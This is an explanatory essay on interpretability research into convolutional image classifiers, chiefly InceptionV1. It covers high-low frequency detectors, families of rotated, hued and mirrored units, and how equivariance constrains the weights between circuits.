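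The spatial weights of the two factors are nearly opposite, so where the LF-factor excites a detector, the HF-factor inhibits it. If they were exact opposites, with A_d = −B_d, the formula would reduce to B_d[p] (l[c] − h[c]), and a single factor with both positive and negative amounts would fit the weights equally well. The split into two factors therefore depends partly on requiring the amounts to be non-negative, but the two groups of inputs do not depend on this requirement because they already differ in the signs of their weights.

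Schubert and colleagues remark that the weights in each column run roughly 1, 2, 1, as in the Sobel filter. This suggests an idealised version of the circuit. Let H and L be the activations of the two factors at nine positions, and let a detector add up L − H, weighted by the Sobel filter from the first section:

```
-1  0  1
-2  0  2
-1  0  1
```

Suppose the left column of the patch is finely textured (H = 1, L = 0) and the right column is smooth (H = 0, L = 1). The right column contributes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The left column also contributes 4, because H has a negative sign and the weights there are negative too. The total is 8. Rotating the patch by 180° changes the total to −8, which the ReLU sets to 0. Rotating it by 90° gives 0, as does a patch that is fine or smooth all over. Three more detectors, with the grid rotated by 90°, 180° and 270°, complete a family, although neither H nor L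 has a direction. In effect, the circuit detects edges in texture rather than in brightness.

The HF-factor can respond to fine stripes regardless of their exact position because it adds up activations that have already passed through a ReLU and therefore cannot cancel one another. A single weighted sum of pixels could not do this. Shifting the pattern by half a period swaps the light and dark stripes, which reverses the sign of the sum (with brightness measured from the average), so the sum averages to zero over all shifts.

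### An exception and a bottleneck

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, count a handful of units in conv2d2, the layer below mixed3a, that detect different textures on different sides. Unit 181, which Schubert and colleagues describe as a texture contrast detector, may be one of them. If the high-low unit 70 in mixed3a took its direction from unit 181, the weights between them should form a solid positive stripe down the middle, where the two textures meet. Instead, unit 181 contributes in the same way as the other high-frequency inputs, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. Schubert and colleagues suggest that it may respond more strongly to high frequencies. This explanation fits the weights, but it rests on one pair of units and does not exclude a small contribution from oriented inputs elsewhere.

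Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that InceptionV1's design may be part of the reason the two factors came out so cleanly. Between conv2d2 and these mixed3a units, a 1×1 bottleneck convolution reduces the input to fewer channels, and a 3×3 convolution then reads from those. The factorized weights are the product of the two convolutions' weights, ignoring the ReLU between them. This product is already built from a limited set of channel combinations, much like the result of the factorization. Schubert and colleagues respond that similar factors appear in other networks that lack the bottleneck.

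They also traced the connections one layer further back, to conv2d1, and again found a high-frequency and a low-frequency factor. To do this, they had to treat the intervening layer as linear, which they concede is not a great approximation.

### From frequency changes to boundaries

In mixed3b, the next layer, high-low units mainly feed boundary detectors. Schubert and colleagues ranked the mixed3b units by the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares) of their weights from all the high-low units. Eight of the top twenty contribute to some form of boundary detection. High-low units also feed units that respond to bumps, lines, curves or textures.

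Unit 345 in mixed3b detects vertical boundaries. It receives input from high-low units, edge detectors, colour-contrast units and line-ending detectors, so a change of frequency is only one of several cues. High-low units that detect a change across a vertical line strongly excite it, whether the fine texture is on the left or the right. Many other mixed3b units also have similar weights for both arrangements. This makes sense for a boundary detector, since an object can be sharper or blurrier than its background. Because the weights are similar, this part of mixed3b largely loses the distinction between a direction and its opposite, which mixed3a preserves.

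High-low frequency detectors are also useful as inhibitory inputs. Unit 314, which detects double boundaries, has strong negative weights from them in places where the object should continue without a break, so a change of frequency there reduces the unit's activation.

In their overview of the early layers, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues suggest that high-low units exist mainly because of boundary detectors, since training creates a feature only if later layers can use it. The weights are consistent with this, but they show how the trained network uses the units rather than why training produced them. Removing the boundary detectors' access to frequency information during training would be a more direct test. The overview also lists four larger-scale high-low units in mixed4a, so the feature does not disappear once boundary detectors have formed.

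### The same units in other networks

Schubert and colleagues found individual high-low units in three other networks trained to classify images. They define a layer's depth as its index divided by the total number of layers.

| Network | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | about 33% |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | about 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | about 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | about 29% |

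The orientations differ slightly between the networks, but in each network the units together cover all 360 degrees. *Zoom In* also includes an example from VGG19, although Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described their evidence on whether features recur across networks as anecdotal at the time.

The factorization gave a high-frequency and a low-frequency factor in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3, again with nearly opposite spatial weights. So both the units and their wiring recur in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50, but Schubert and colleagues show only the units for InceptionV4.

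Entezari and Bair's work on AlexNet is a useful independent check because they began from a different question. Neurophysiologists had found neurons in area V4 of the macaque visual cortex that respond more to blurred shapes than to sharp ones. Entezari and Bair showed AlexNet 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur to find units with the same preference. In the second convolutional layer, 28 of 256 units met their looser criterion, and only a few of those marked a boundary between sharp and blurred regions. The method was bound to miss many boundary-marking units, because blurring the whole shape may raise the response from one side of a unit's field of view while lowering it from the other.

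They therefore examined all 256 units by eye, using the patches that most excited and most suppressed each unit out of about 36 million image patches. They judged that 36 units (14%) mainly detect boundaries between sharp and blurred regions, and that another 16 do so as a secondary function. For unit 41, the most suppressive patches had texture where the most exciting ones were smooth, and vice versa. The opposing weights in Schubert and colleagues' circuits would produce this pattern.

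The share in AlexNet is more than twice the 6% in mixed3a, but different people judged which units to count in each case. Some of the AlexNet units also respond to other properties. Unit 203, for example, responds most strongly to small red targets against a plain whitish area.

All these networks were trained on ImageNet, whose photographs often show a sharp subject against a soft background. Schubert and colleagues also examined a version of AlexNet trained on Places scenes and found three candidates, for the directions down-up, left-right and up-down, which they describe only as approximate high-low units. This suggests that the feature does not depend on ImageNet, but three candidates are too few to establish a family that covers all orientations.

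### A parallel in mouse visual cortex

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* that some neuroscientists thought high-low units might be a feature found first in artificial networks and later in animals. Entezari and Bair made a similar prediction for the visual cortex. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, have since found neurons that partly fit the description of these units.

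Researchers showed awake mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs and recorded activity in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to images. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71 after correcting for noise. For each neuron, they then computed the image that should excite it most, along with 20 variants that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping at least 85% of the predicted response. The same neurons' average response to these variants was 75% of their response to the best image.

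For many neurons, the variants had one part where different crops from the same texture all activated the neuron, and another where the pattern had to stay fixed. Recordings from the animals support this division well. Ding and colleagues built new stimuli with this structure, and these drove the neurons to 86% of their response to the original variants, compared with only 31% for stimuli with one variable texture throughout.

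The evidence on frequency depends more heavily on the predictive models. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons from six mice, 76.5% preferred a higher median frequency in the variable part than in the fixed part. Ding and colleagues also ran a test in the models, but not in the animals, using photographs of birds with the outlines marked. They filled the bird and the background with striped gratings. For 99.1% of the neurons, the crop with the highest predicted response contained an outline rather than a single grating. The gratings on the two sides of the outline differed only in frequency for 39.2% of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Most simulated simple and complex cells, the two classical types, preferred a single grating.

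Ding and colleagues cite Schubert and colleagues and propose that this arrangement may be common to biological and artificial systems for detecting boundaries. The two are similar, but less so than one might infer from the figure of 76.5%. That figure is the share of neurons with a higher median frequency in one part than in the other, a much weaker requirement than the one for the fifteen units in mixed3a. When Ding and colleagues inserted crops from natural photographs into one part at a time, frequency correlated only weakly with predicted response, with a median of 0.09 for the variable part and −0.14 for the fixed part. The fixed part also requires a particular pattern, whereas the LF-factor responds to low frequencies in general.

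The study gives no direct evidence about rotated copies. Its main results describe how the two parts of a neuron's field of view differ, but not the direction of the line between them. To form a family, neurons would need the same preferences on each side of the line but different line directions. Ding and colleagues could measure those directions because they already have a mask of the two parts for every neuron they analysed. They would then need to rotate the stimuli to see whether one neuron's response falls as another's rises, as Cammarata and colleagues did with the curve units.

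## Edges, hues, sizes and mirror images: the other families

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b and the fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a are 25 of the 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI sorted all these units by hand into groups of similar features, using feature visualizations, photographs and the weights between layers. Many of the groups are families of copies of one feature, which differ in orientation in some families and in hue, size or handedness in others.

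The evidence for the groups is uneven because the researchers studied a few in great depth but spent only a few minutes on many units. They regard some groups as categories of convenience. Automatic labels can mislead. One method matched unit 372 of mixed3b to cats, but the unit seems to respond to whiskers that point left. The larger families in mixed3b have some independent support. Olah and colleagues trained another network in which half the units had 16 built-in rotated copies, and it also learned detectors for curves, boundaries, parted fur and *divots*, which are sharp curves that stick out.

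### The families by layer

Two families, Gabor filters and *colour contrast* units, make up most of the first layer, conv2d0. Colour contrast units respond to one hue on one side and roughly the opposite hue on the other. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter article about the sorting, puts the two families' combined share at 85%, or about 54 of the 64 units.

Gabor filters almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. Each filter misses edges at positions where its response is negative, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero, but the other filter in the pair responds there. In conv2d1, *complex Gabor* units combine such pairs across similar orientations. They respond to an edge whichever side is dark, and they tolerate small changes in its position.

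| Layer | Main families |
|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | Complex Gabors, colour contrast, low-frequency patterns |
| conv2d2 | Lines (about 25% of units), tiny curves, corners, diverging lines, hatch and other textures, colour contrast, colour centre-surround, one tiny circle |
| mixed3a | Curves, high-low frequency (15 units), small circles and eyes, triangles, black-and-white versus colour, early fur detectors |
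| mixed3b | Curves (10 units), boundaries, divots, parted fur, circles, S-curves, spirals, colour centre-surround, crude small heads |
| mixed4a | Large circles, large high-low frequency (4 units) |

Fur detectors respond to hair that parts in a particular direction, as on a person's head. They probably exist because ImageNet contains many dogs, so a network trained on other photographs might lack them.

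Circle detectors appear in a wide range of sizes, with small ones in early layers and large ones later. Olah and colleagues find that copies of different sizes usually sit in different layers. This makes sense because a unit in a deeper layer receives input from a larger area of the image. But size then fits the definition f(gx) = g f(x) awkwardly. Enlarging a circle shifts the response from a unit in one layer to a unit in another, so f would have to include the activations of several layers at once. A size family is also a limited run of copies, because repeated enlargement never returns a feature to its original size, whereas repeated rotation can return it to its original orientation.

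### How a shape's symmetry sets the size of its family

Rotated families differ in how far a feature must turn before it looks the same again. A curve must turn 360°, a line 180°, and a hatch texture of crossed lines 90°. Olah and colleagues found that the corresponding families of units repeat at the same angles.

A standard result in group theory turns this into a count:

number of distinct copies = size of the group ÷ number of transformations that leave the shape unchanged.

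To see why, suppose that k members of the group leave a shape unchanged. Applying any of these k and then a transformation g produces the same copy as g alone. No other transformation produces that copy, because if h did, then h followed by the inverse of g would leave the shape unchanged, and h would be one of the k combinations already counted. The group therefore divides into sets of k transformations, one set for each distinct copy.

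The table uses a group of 32 transformations, made up of 16 rotations in steps of 22.5° and 16 flips across mirror lines 11.25° apart. We assume that each shape is centred and that any axes of symmetry it has lie along these lines.

| Shape | Transformations that leave it unchanged | Distinct copies |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | All 32 | 1 |
| Hatch of evenly crossed lines | Four quarter turns and four flips | 4 |
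| Line | 0°, 180°, and flips along and across the line | 8 |
| Simple curve | 0° and one flip | 16 |
| S-curve | 0° and 180° | 16, in two mirror classes of 8 |
| Shape without symmetry, such as a one-armed spiral | 0° only | 32, in two mirror classes of 16 |

The simple curve and the S-curve have the same number of copies, but only the S-curve has a mirror image that rotation can't produce. Flipping an upward-bulging curve top to bottom makes it bulge downward, and so does rotating it by half a turn. No rotation turns an S into a reversed S, which bends the way a Z does.

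The same reasoning works for any shape. If a shape has a mirror symmetry, all its flipped copies are also rotated copies. Let m be a flip that leaves the shape unchanged, and let f be any other flip. Applying f gives the same result as applying m and then f, and two flips in succession always make a rotation. If a shape has no mirror symmetry, none of its flipped copies is a rotated copy. If a flip f and a rotation r did produce the same copy, then f followed by the inverse of r would be a flip that left the shape unchanged, so the shape would have a mirror symmetry.

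This is why the ten curve units have no separate mirrored family. Adding ten flips to their ten rotations gives 20 transformations, but two of these leave a curve unchanged, so there are still only ten distinct copies. Rotating an S-curve detector cannot produce its mirror image, and Olah and colleagues list S-curve detectors among the units that come in flipped pairs.

Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, checked part of this in mixed3b by training a dictionary of features with the same 32 transformations. Each feature has 32 blocks of numbers, one per transformation, and each block describes the layer's activations after that transformation of the image. If two blocks are similar, the layer responds almost identically to both versions of the image. For curve features, the blocks matched only after a full 360°, while for one line feature they also matched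 after 180°. Gorton illustrates this with three features of decreasing curvature. An S-curve would be a harder test, because none of its mirrored blocks should match any of its rotated ones.

The rule gives the number of possible copies at a given spacing, but a trained network might not learn all of them. The 22.5° spacing is arbitrary, and halving it would double every count except the circle's. The ratios between the other counts would stay the same, which makes them more useful than the counts themselves. To cover all orientations at the same spacing, a network needs twice as many detectors for a curve as for a line, and twice as many for a shape without symmetry as for a curve.

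### Hue and orientation together

Colour contrast units vary in both hue and orientation, and the two interact. Take a unit that responds to red on the left and cyan, the opposite hue, on the right. Turning its preferred pattern by 180° puts cyan on the left and red on the right. Moving every hue 180° round the colour wheel does the same, because red becomes cyan and cyan becomes red. Olah and colleagues express this as

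(hue + 180°, orientation) = (hue, orientation + 180°).

The Sobel filter has the same property in black and white, since negating all its weights rotates it by 180°.

Suppose there are eight hues and eight orientations, each in steps of 45° round a full circle. This makes 64 combinations but only 32 distinct units, because each unit has two descriptions. For example, "red on the left, cyan on the right" and "cyan on the right, red on the left" describe the same unit. The counting rule also gives 32, because the group has 8 × 8 = 64 members and two of them leave a unit unchanged: the identity, and a half turn of the image combined with a half turn of the colour wheel. Olah and colleagues draw the family as a chart in which orientation covers 360° and hue only 180°. The bottom row continues at the top, shifted sideways by 180° of orientation.

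*Colour centre-surround* units respond to one hue in the middle and the opposite hue around it. Rotation doesn't change this pattern, so the same 64 transformations produce only eight different units, one for each central hue. Green inside purple is a different feature from purple inside green because rotation can't swap the middle and the surround.

Units that compare colour with its absence appear from mixed3a onward and form another kind of family. An ideal unit of this type responds to any colour on one side and grey on the other. Eight hue shifts leave it unchanged, so the family has eight members that differ only in orientation.

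Real units are less tidy. Some respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and their weights are correspondingly more complicated.

### Hue as a ring

Hue is continuous and circular, like orientation, so hue detectors might be spaced around a ring of hues, as curve detectors seem to be around a ring of orientations. Much of the recent evidence comes from image generators rather than classifiers. Many generators contain an autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers (its *latents*) and can rebuild the picture from them.

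Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Color Subspace*, encoded 400 plain-coloured images with the autoencoder of FLUX.1, a text-to-image generator. Three dimensions accounted for all the variance in the average latents. One ran from dark to light. In the plane of the other two, hue formed a circle, with saturation as the distance from the centre. The structure resembles two cones joined at their bases, with black and white at the tips. Moving latents within this space during generation changed the colours of the finished picture, so the generator uses it. Pach and colleagues found similar structures in the autoencoders of three other generators.

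An earlier analysis of Stable Diffusion, *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (2025), also found a ring, though a less exact one. The circular correlation between an image's hue and its angle in the latent space was −0.69, negative because the two angles run in opposite directions.

Neither result shows that training created the ring, because the pixel values already contain one. Red, green and blue values form a cube, and the hues form a ring around its diagonal from black to white. An encoder that only stretched and rotated this cube would produce a similar ring. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) attributes the colour structure of such latents to the statistics of natural images, and finds that it is only partly separate from spatial content. The ring may therefore be less clean for photographs than for plain-coloured images.

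Evidence from networks that aren't part of an image generator is less direct. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) studies eleven vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them together. It compares how similarly each network represents 330 colour samples with a model of how people group colours. In networks trained to match images with text, the agreement was high at the input and then declined steadily. In the larger of two networks trained on ImageNet labels, it dropped sharply in the middle layers and stayed low, while in the smaller one it partly recovered. Only the two networks trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images stayed in agreement with the model through to the output.

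*Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy* (2020) reports the opposite trend. The arrangement of colours became more like human perception with depth, and the match was closest in the penultimate layer. That network was trained to identify surface colours under changing light, so training favoured preserving colour information. Object labels depend less on colour, which could explain why Olah and colleagues found colour centre-surround units in InceptionV1 only up to the seventh or eighth layer. Igali and Shamoi caution that their networks also differ in training data, size and other respects, so the training task may not be the cause.

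These studies give stronger evidence for a ring of hues than for a ring of hue detectors in InceptionV1. A direct test would shift the hues of photographs step by step and record whether each colour unit's response falls as the next one's rises. Gorton suggests extending the crosscoder method to hue rotation, which would compare all of a layer's features this way at once.

### From rotated copies to mirrored pairs

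In the middle layers of InceptionV1, rotated copies become less prominent and left-right mirrored pairs become common. Olah and colleagues show dog snout detectors that face in opposite directions. In another pair, one unit responds to a human to the left of an animal, and the other to a human to the right. Olah and colleagues describe this trend from inspection and give no counts of units.

The counting rule explains part of it. Most shapes in the early layers have mirror symmetry, including edges, lines, simple curves, divots and evenly parted fur. Their mirror images are already among their rotated copies, so they can't form separate mirrored pairs. Such pairs are possible only for units that respond to patterns without mirror symmetry, such as the S-curves of mixed3b or a dog's head in profile.

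The loss of rotated copies has another explanation, probably that photographs usually show dogs upright but facing either way. A head in profile has no symmetry, so the group of 32 transformations would give it 32 copies, but the middle layers mainly have two, both upright. In effect, the group has shrunk to the identity and the left-right flip, so a profile has two copies and a symmetrical face seen from the front has one.

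### Snout length, species and viewpoint

Olah and colleagues also use "equivariance" for units that are not related by a rotation, flip or hue shift. Their examples include units for long- and short-snouted dog heads, whose variation does not form a mathematical group, and human and dog versions of the same feature. They also found units that vary with camera perspective in a model trained on Places365.

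Swapping "human" and "dog" forms a group of two elements, because swapping twice restores the original. But this group acts on descriptions of photographs, and no fixed rule for changing pixels corresponds to it. Camera movements also form a group, but they act on the three-dimensional scene. A photograph doesn't show the surfaces that would come into view from another position, so it doesn't determine what the moved camera would see.

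The human-beside-animal units combine the loose and strict senses of the word. Swapping the human and the animal in one unit's preferred scene gives the same arrangement as flipping the scene left to right, much as rotating the colour wheel by 180 degrees gives the same colour contrast unit as rotating the image by 180 degrees. A program can flip any photograph, but it has no equally simple way to swap the human and the animal.

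Grouping these cases fits Olah and colleagues' informal account of equivariance, in which switching between units is equivalent to transforming the input. But the broader usage makes the claim harder to test. With a rotated family, a researcher can rotate the photographs that excite one unit and predict which other unit will respond. For snout length or species, the researcher needs photographs of different animals, which also differ in fur, pose and background, and any of these could cause a difference in response. Corresponding weights would be better evidence that such units belong together.

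## How the connections between families repeat

If two units are rotated copies of each other, their connections should be rotated copies too. Take a curve detector that receives strong input from an edge detector just above it. The same curve detector turned anticlockwise by 90° should receive equally strong input from the turned edge detector, now just to its left. Olah and colleagues found this pattern in many parts of InceptionV1 and wrote it as a rule about weights:

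W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)).

Here a is a unit in one layer, b is a unit in the next, and T is a transformation such as a quarter turn. T(a) is the unit that detects the transformed version of a's feature.

The rule for shifts has the same form, with T moving both positions by the same distance. Convolution guarantees the shift rule exactly, but InceptionV1 learned the rotation rule in training and follows it only approximately. Some other networks, such as those of Cohen and Welling, enforce the rotation rule by design.

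### Why the rule preserves equivariance

In a convolutional layer, the connection from a to b is a small grid of weights, with one weight for each position p of the input relative to the output. Rotation has to turn this grid as well, so the full rule is

W(T(a) → T(b))[T(p)] = W(a → b)[p].

A layer that obeys this rule passes equivariance on to the next layer. Before the ReLU, the value of b at one place in the image is a constant plus the sum, over all inputs a and positions p, of W(a → b)[p] times the activation of a at p. If the image is turned about that place and the input units are equivariant, the activation that a had at p becomes the activation of T(a) at T(p). The value of T(b) is then its constant plus the sum, over all a and p, of W(T(a) → T(b))[T(p)] times the old activation of a at p. By the rule, this equals the old value of b if b and T(b) have the same constant. The ReLU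 acts on each unit separately, so it preserves this equality.

Suppose two connected families each have ten orientations. There are 100 grids between them, but under the rule only ten need explaining, because the other 90 are rotated copies of those ten.

Some units, such as circle detectors, stay the same under rotation, so T(a) = a. Olah and colleagues sort circuits by whether the inputs, the outputs or both change under T. If neither changes, the grid must be symmetric. Bökman and Kahl (2023) point this out for mirror flips in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*.

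### Oriented units from unoriented inputs

When only the outputs change, the rule becomes W(a → T(b))[T(p)] = W(a → b)[p]. All members of the output family use the same inputs, and their weight grids differ only by the transformation T. Olah and colleagues call this an invariant→equivariant circuit. Two examples are the high-low frequency detectors and the units that compare colour with its absence.

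These colour units get their input from two non-directional combinations of earlier units, one that responds to colour in general and one that responds to black and white. Each colour unit takes colour input from one side and black-and-white input from the other, and this arrangement rotates from one member of the family to the next.

A network can detect the absence of colour with simple weights. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* describes a black-and-white unit in mixed3a whose large weights come from colour units and are almost all negative. It computes roughly NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …). For example, a unit with a constant of 1 and a weight of −1 from each colour unit outputs 1 on a grey patch and 0 once any colour unit reaches 1.

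The connections into the two human-beside-animal units follow the same kind of pattern, for a left-right flip. Human detectors excite each unit from the side where the human should be and inhibit it from the other side. Other inputs, mainly dog detectors, do the reverse. Flipping one unit's grids left to right gives approximately the other's.

### Unoriented units from oriented inputs

The connections can also run from a family to a single unit. In this equivariant→invariant case, T(b) = b, so the rule is W(T(a) → b)[T(p)] = W(a → b)[p]. Olah and colleagues describe the result as the earlier weight pattern transposed, with inputs and outputs swapped.

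Green-purple contrast units, for example, combine into a unit for a green spot on a purple background. Green is to the right of the spot's left edge and below its top edge. Each edge matches the contrast unit whose green side faces the middle, so the unit's orientation rotates with its position around the spot. For a purple spot on green, the green sides have to face outwards, so the same contrast units can serve both outputs, with each grid of weights rotated by 180°.

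Line units combine into circle units in a similar way. The complex Gabors of conv2d1, which are among the first units with line-like responses, feed both a small circle unit and a unit for diverging lines. These two units differ only in whether the lines that excite them run perpendicular to the radius or along it. A vertical line excites the circle unit when it is to the left or right of the centre, where a circle's outline is vertical. It excites the diverging-lines unit when it is above or below the centre, where a line running outward is vertical.

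Curve detectors combine into circle detectors if the curves bend round the centre, and into *evolute* detectors if they face away from it. This circuit also recurs at several sizes. Small curves in conv2d2 make small circles in mixed3a, medium curves in mixed3a make medium evolutes in mixed3b, and large curves in mixed3b make large circles and evolutes in mixed4a. Enlargement takes the place of T here, except that it also moves both units to a later layer. The circuits match less closely across sizes than across angles. For instance, the small circle unit in mixed3a also receives input from a primitive circle detector in conv2d2.

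Sometimes one kind of circuit directly follows the other. For example, the oriented colour-versus-grey units feed units that detect colour around a grey centre or grey around a coloured centre, so the network creates a direction in one step and partly discards it in the next.

The most elaborate case involves dog heads. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe two mirrored pathways that run through three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other, then join in units that respond to a head facing either way. In this last step, the grids of weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in opposite directions, so the snouts meet at the same point.

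Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, reports that removing the unit for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This is evidence against the idea that the network recognises dogs just by responding to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. The network therefore depends on the separate pathways, although *Zoom In* also mentions more direct routes from parts of the head to the later units. Most of the evidence about these circuits comes from reading weights, and this is one of the few cases in which researchers changed the network.

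### Families at both ends

When both the inputs and the outputs form families, the weight of each connection depends only on the relation between the two units. Olah and colleagues call circuits of this kind equivariant→equivariant and illustrate them with hue. A colour centre-surround unit in one layer is excited by the unit for the same hue in the previous layer and inhibited by units for slightly different hues. Weights from units for very different hues are close to zero.

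In an idealised version with eight hues, 45° apart, the weights into the first unit would be +, −, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −. The weights into the second unit would be −, +, −, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, which is the same list moved one place round the circle. The grids don't turn, because a change of hue doesn't move anything in the image.

In earlier layers, connections between very different hues are also inhibitory. Olah and colleagues attribute the difference to later layers receiving inputs that already separate these hues, which leaves only similar ones to tell apart. The rule applies to both stages because it requires only that equal differences in hue have equal weights, whatever those weights are.

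Colour contrast units also feed line detectors. They excite a nearly horizontal line detector when the colour differs above and below the line, and inhibit it when the colour differs between left and right. The reverse is true of the vertical line detector. In both cases the particular hues make no difference, so the circuit is equivariant→equivariant for rotation and equivariant→invariant for hue.

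Shifting the hue of a contrast unit by 180° is the same as rotating it by 180°, so weights that ignore hue must be the same for a contrast unit and its rotated copy. A line also looks the same after a 180° rotation, so detecting it doesn't require telling the two contrast units apart.

### Curve to curve in a four-by-four table

The early curve units in mixed3a feed the curve units in mixed3b. Olah and colleagues choose four units from each layer, 90° apart, and show the grid of weights for each of the sixteen pairs. If A, B, C and D are the grids that lead into the later unit at 0°, the rule determines the other twelve grids in the table.

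| Later unit | Early unit at 0° | Early unit at 90° | Early unit at 180° | Early unit at 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | A | B | C | D |
| 90° | D turned 90° | A turned 90° | B turned 90° | C turned 90° |
| 180° | C turned 180° | D turned 180° | A turned 180° | B turned 180° |
| 270° | B turned 270° | C turned 270° | D turned 270° | A turned 270° |

The whole table can be worked out from one row, because each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with every grid turned by another 90°. The entry at the right-hand end moves to the left-hand end. For example, the connection from the early unit at 90° to the later unit at 180° must be D turned by 180°, because the early unit is 270° ahead of the later one.

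Grid A connects units with the same orientation. Its weights are positive along the curve and surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. At each point along a large curve, an early unit that detects a smaller curve in a similar orientation adds to the response. *Zoom In* calls these smaller curves "tangent curves". Grid C connects units with opposite orientations, and its weights along the curve are negative. Olah and colleagues describe the entries off the diagonal as inhibitory in general, but they explain only the cases of same and opposite orientation.

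The real grids are 5×5. The 3×3 sketch below reduces A to three positive weights along a curve that bulges upward, and shows how it rotates as you move down the diagonal of the table.

```
 0°         90°        180°       270°
0 1 0      0 1 0      0 0 0      0 1 0
1 0 1      1 0 0      1 0 1      0 0 1
0 0 0      0 1 0      0 1 0      0 1 0
```

Sixteen 5×5 grids contain 400 weights, but under the rule only 100 are independent. If the rule also holds for flips, even fewer are. The flip that leaves the curve at 0° unchanged swaps the curves at 90° and 270°, so D is the mirror image of B, while A and C are each their own mirror image. A mirror-symmetric 5×5 grid has 15 independent weights, so A, B and C together have 15 + 25 + 15 = 55. If the weights followed the rule exactly, these 55 would determine all 400.

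The inhibition from the opposite orientation may also explain why the echoes, the early units' weak responses to a curve turned by 180°, disappear in the later units. Suppose the echo is a third as high as the main response, and A and C have equal and opposite strength. A curve at the preferred orientation gives 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and a curve turned by 180° gives 1/3 − 1 = −2/3, which the ReLU sets to zero. Subtracting the response at the opposite angle removes the second of the harmonics described earlier and doubles the first. This calculation ignores the positions of the weights, and the real strengths may not be equal.

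The table also leaves out orientations between the four. *Zoom In* reports that when an early unit and a later unit differ by a small angle, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the early unit fits better. This is expected, because an arc's direction changes from one end to the other.

### A curve detector written by hand

*Curve Circuits* traces the connections back to earlier layers and uses them to build curve detectors from scratch. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, Gabor filters combine into short, rough lines ("proto-lines"), which combine into lines and early curves, which then combine into the curve detectors of mixed3b. At each stage, a family has positive weights along the tangent of the shape it helps to build. For instance, a line unit in conv2d2 excites an early curve unit in mixed3a at positions where the curve runs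 in the same direction as the line.

To test this account, one member of the team set the weights of a new network without looking at those of InceptionV1. Olah describes it as a reimplementation of hundreds of units across five layers, in which a small Python program fills in the weights. The hand-written curve units respond to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's do.

This is strong evidence that the described algorithm can detect curves, because a vague or mistaken description could hardly have produced working weights. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1's own weights follow the rule, because different weights can produce similar tuning. The comparison also favours the hand-written units, since the stimuli were plain drawings and, according to Shah, the hand-written version lacks the original's robustness to colour and texture. InceptionV1's circuit must therefore contain something the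 simple account leaves out. Texture units may be part of what is missing, since the notes on contributions in *Curve Circuits* mention that shape units incorporate increasingly sophisticated texture units from layer to layer.

The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters. Shah estimates that equivariance reduces this number by about a factor of 50, which would leave roughly 1,000 to understand. Equivariance groups weights into sets of copies, and a set can't have more members than there are transformations. Ten rotations and ten flips allow at most 20 copies, so the rest of the reduction must come from other symmetries, such as hue, or from a looser way of counting.

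### How closely trained weights follow the rule

Olah and colleagues show the weights of InceptionV1 as pictures but don't quantify how far the weights depart from the rule. Researchers have since measured related properties in other convolutional networks.

In *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (2025), Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues averaged all the grids in a layer and compared the mean grid with its seven rotated and mirrored versions. If the weight rule holds for every pair of units, the mean grid must be symmetric, because each transformation only swaps grids within the average. The mean grids of image classifiers trained on ImageNet, CIFAR and Places365, including Inception-V3, a successor of InceptionV1, were highly symmetric in most layers. Networks with random weights did not have this symmetry, so it comes from training.

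However, the test is easy to pass. A layer of only round filters would pass it, as would one whose irregular departures from the rule cancel out in the average. Alsallakh and colleagues compare scores layer by layer for two networks. In both, the first layer scored lowest, although it contains some of the clearest rotated families. This may be because Gabor filters come in pairs with opposite signs. The two filters in each pair cancel in the average, leaving a small, irregular remainder.

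Alsallakh and colleagues also traced some of the asymmetry to the border of zeros added around images, rather than to the content of the images. In ResNet-18, the symmetry dropped sharply in layers whose filters move two pixels per step. With images 224 pixels wide, these filters meet the zeros only at the top and left. In the related ResNet-50, training on images 225 pixels wide reduced the asymmetry.

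Bökman and Kahl devised a stricter test for left-right flips. They flipped every filter in a trained network, renumbered the channels so that the flipped filters matched the originals as closely as possible, and averaged the two sets of weights. Averaging has no effect if the network obeys the rule exactly, because the flipped and renumbered weights are the same as the originals. Otherwise, it blurs the filters and usually lowers the accuracy. The table gives this drop as a share of the accuracy before averaging.

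| Network | Training | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11 on CIFAR-10 | Without mirrored images | 5.0% |
| VGG11 on CIFAR-10 | With mirrored images | 4.0% |
| VGG11 on CIFAR-10 | Also with a penalty if a flip changes the output | 0.2% |
| VGG11 on CIFAR-10 | Mirror symmetry built in | 0.1% |
| ResNet50 on ImageNet | Older standard method | 3.8% |
| ResNet50 on ImageNet | Newer standard method | 5.5% |
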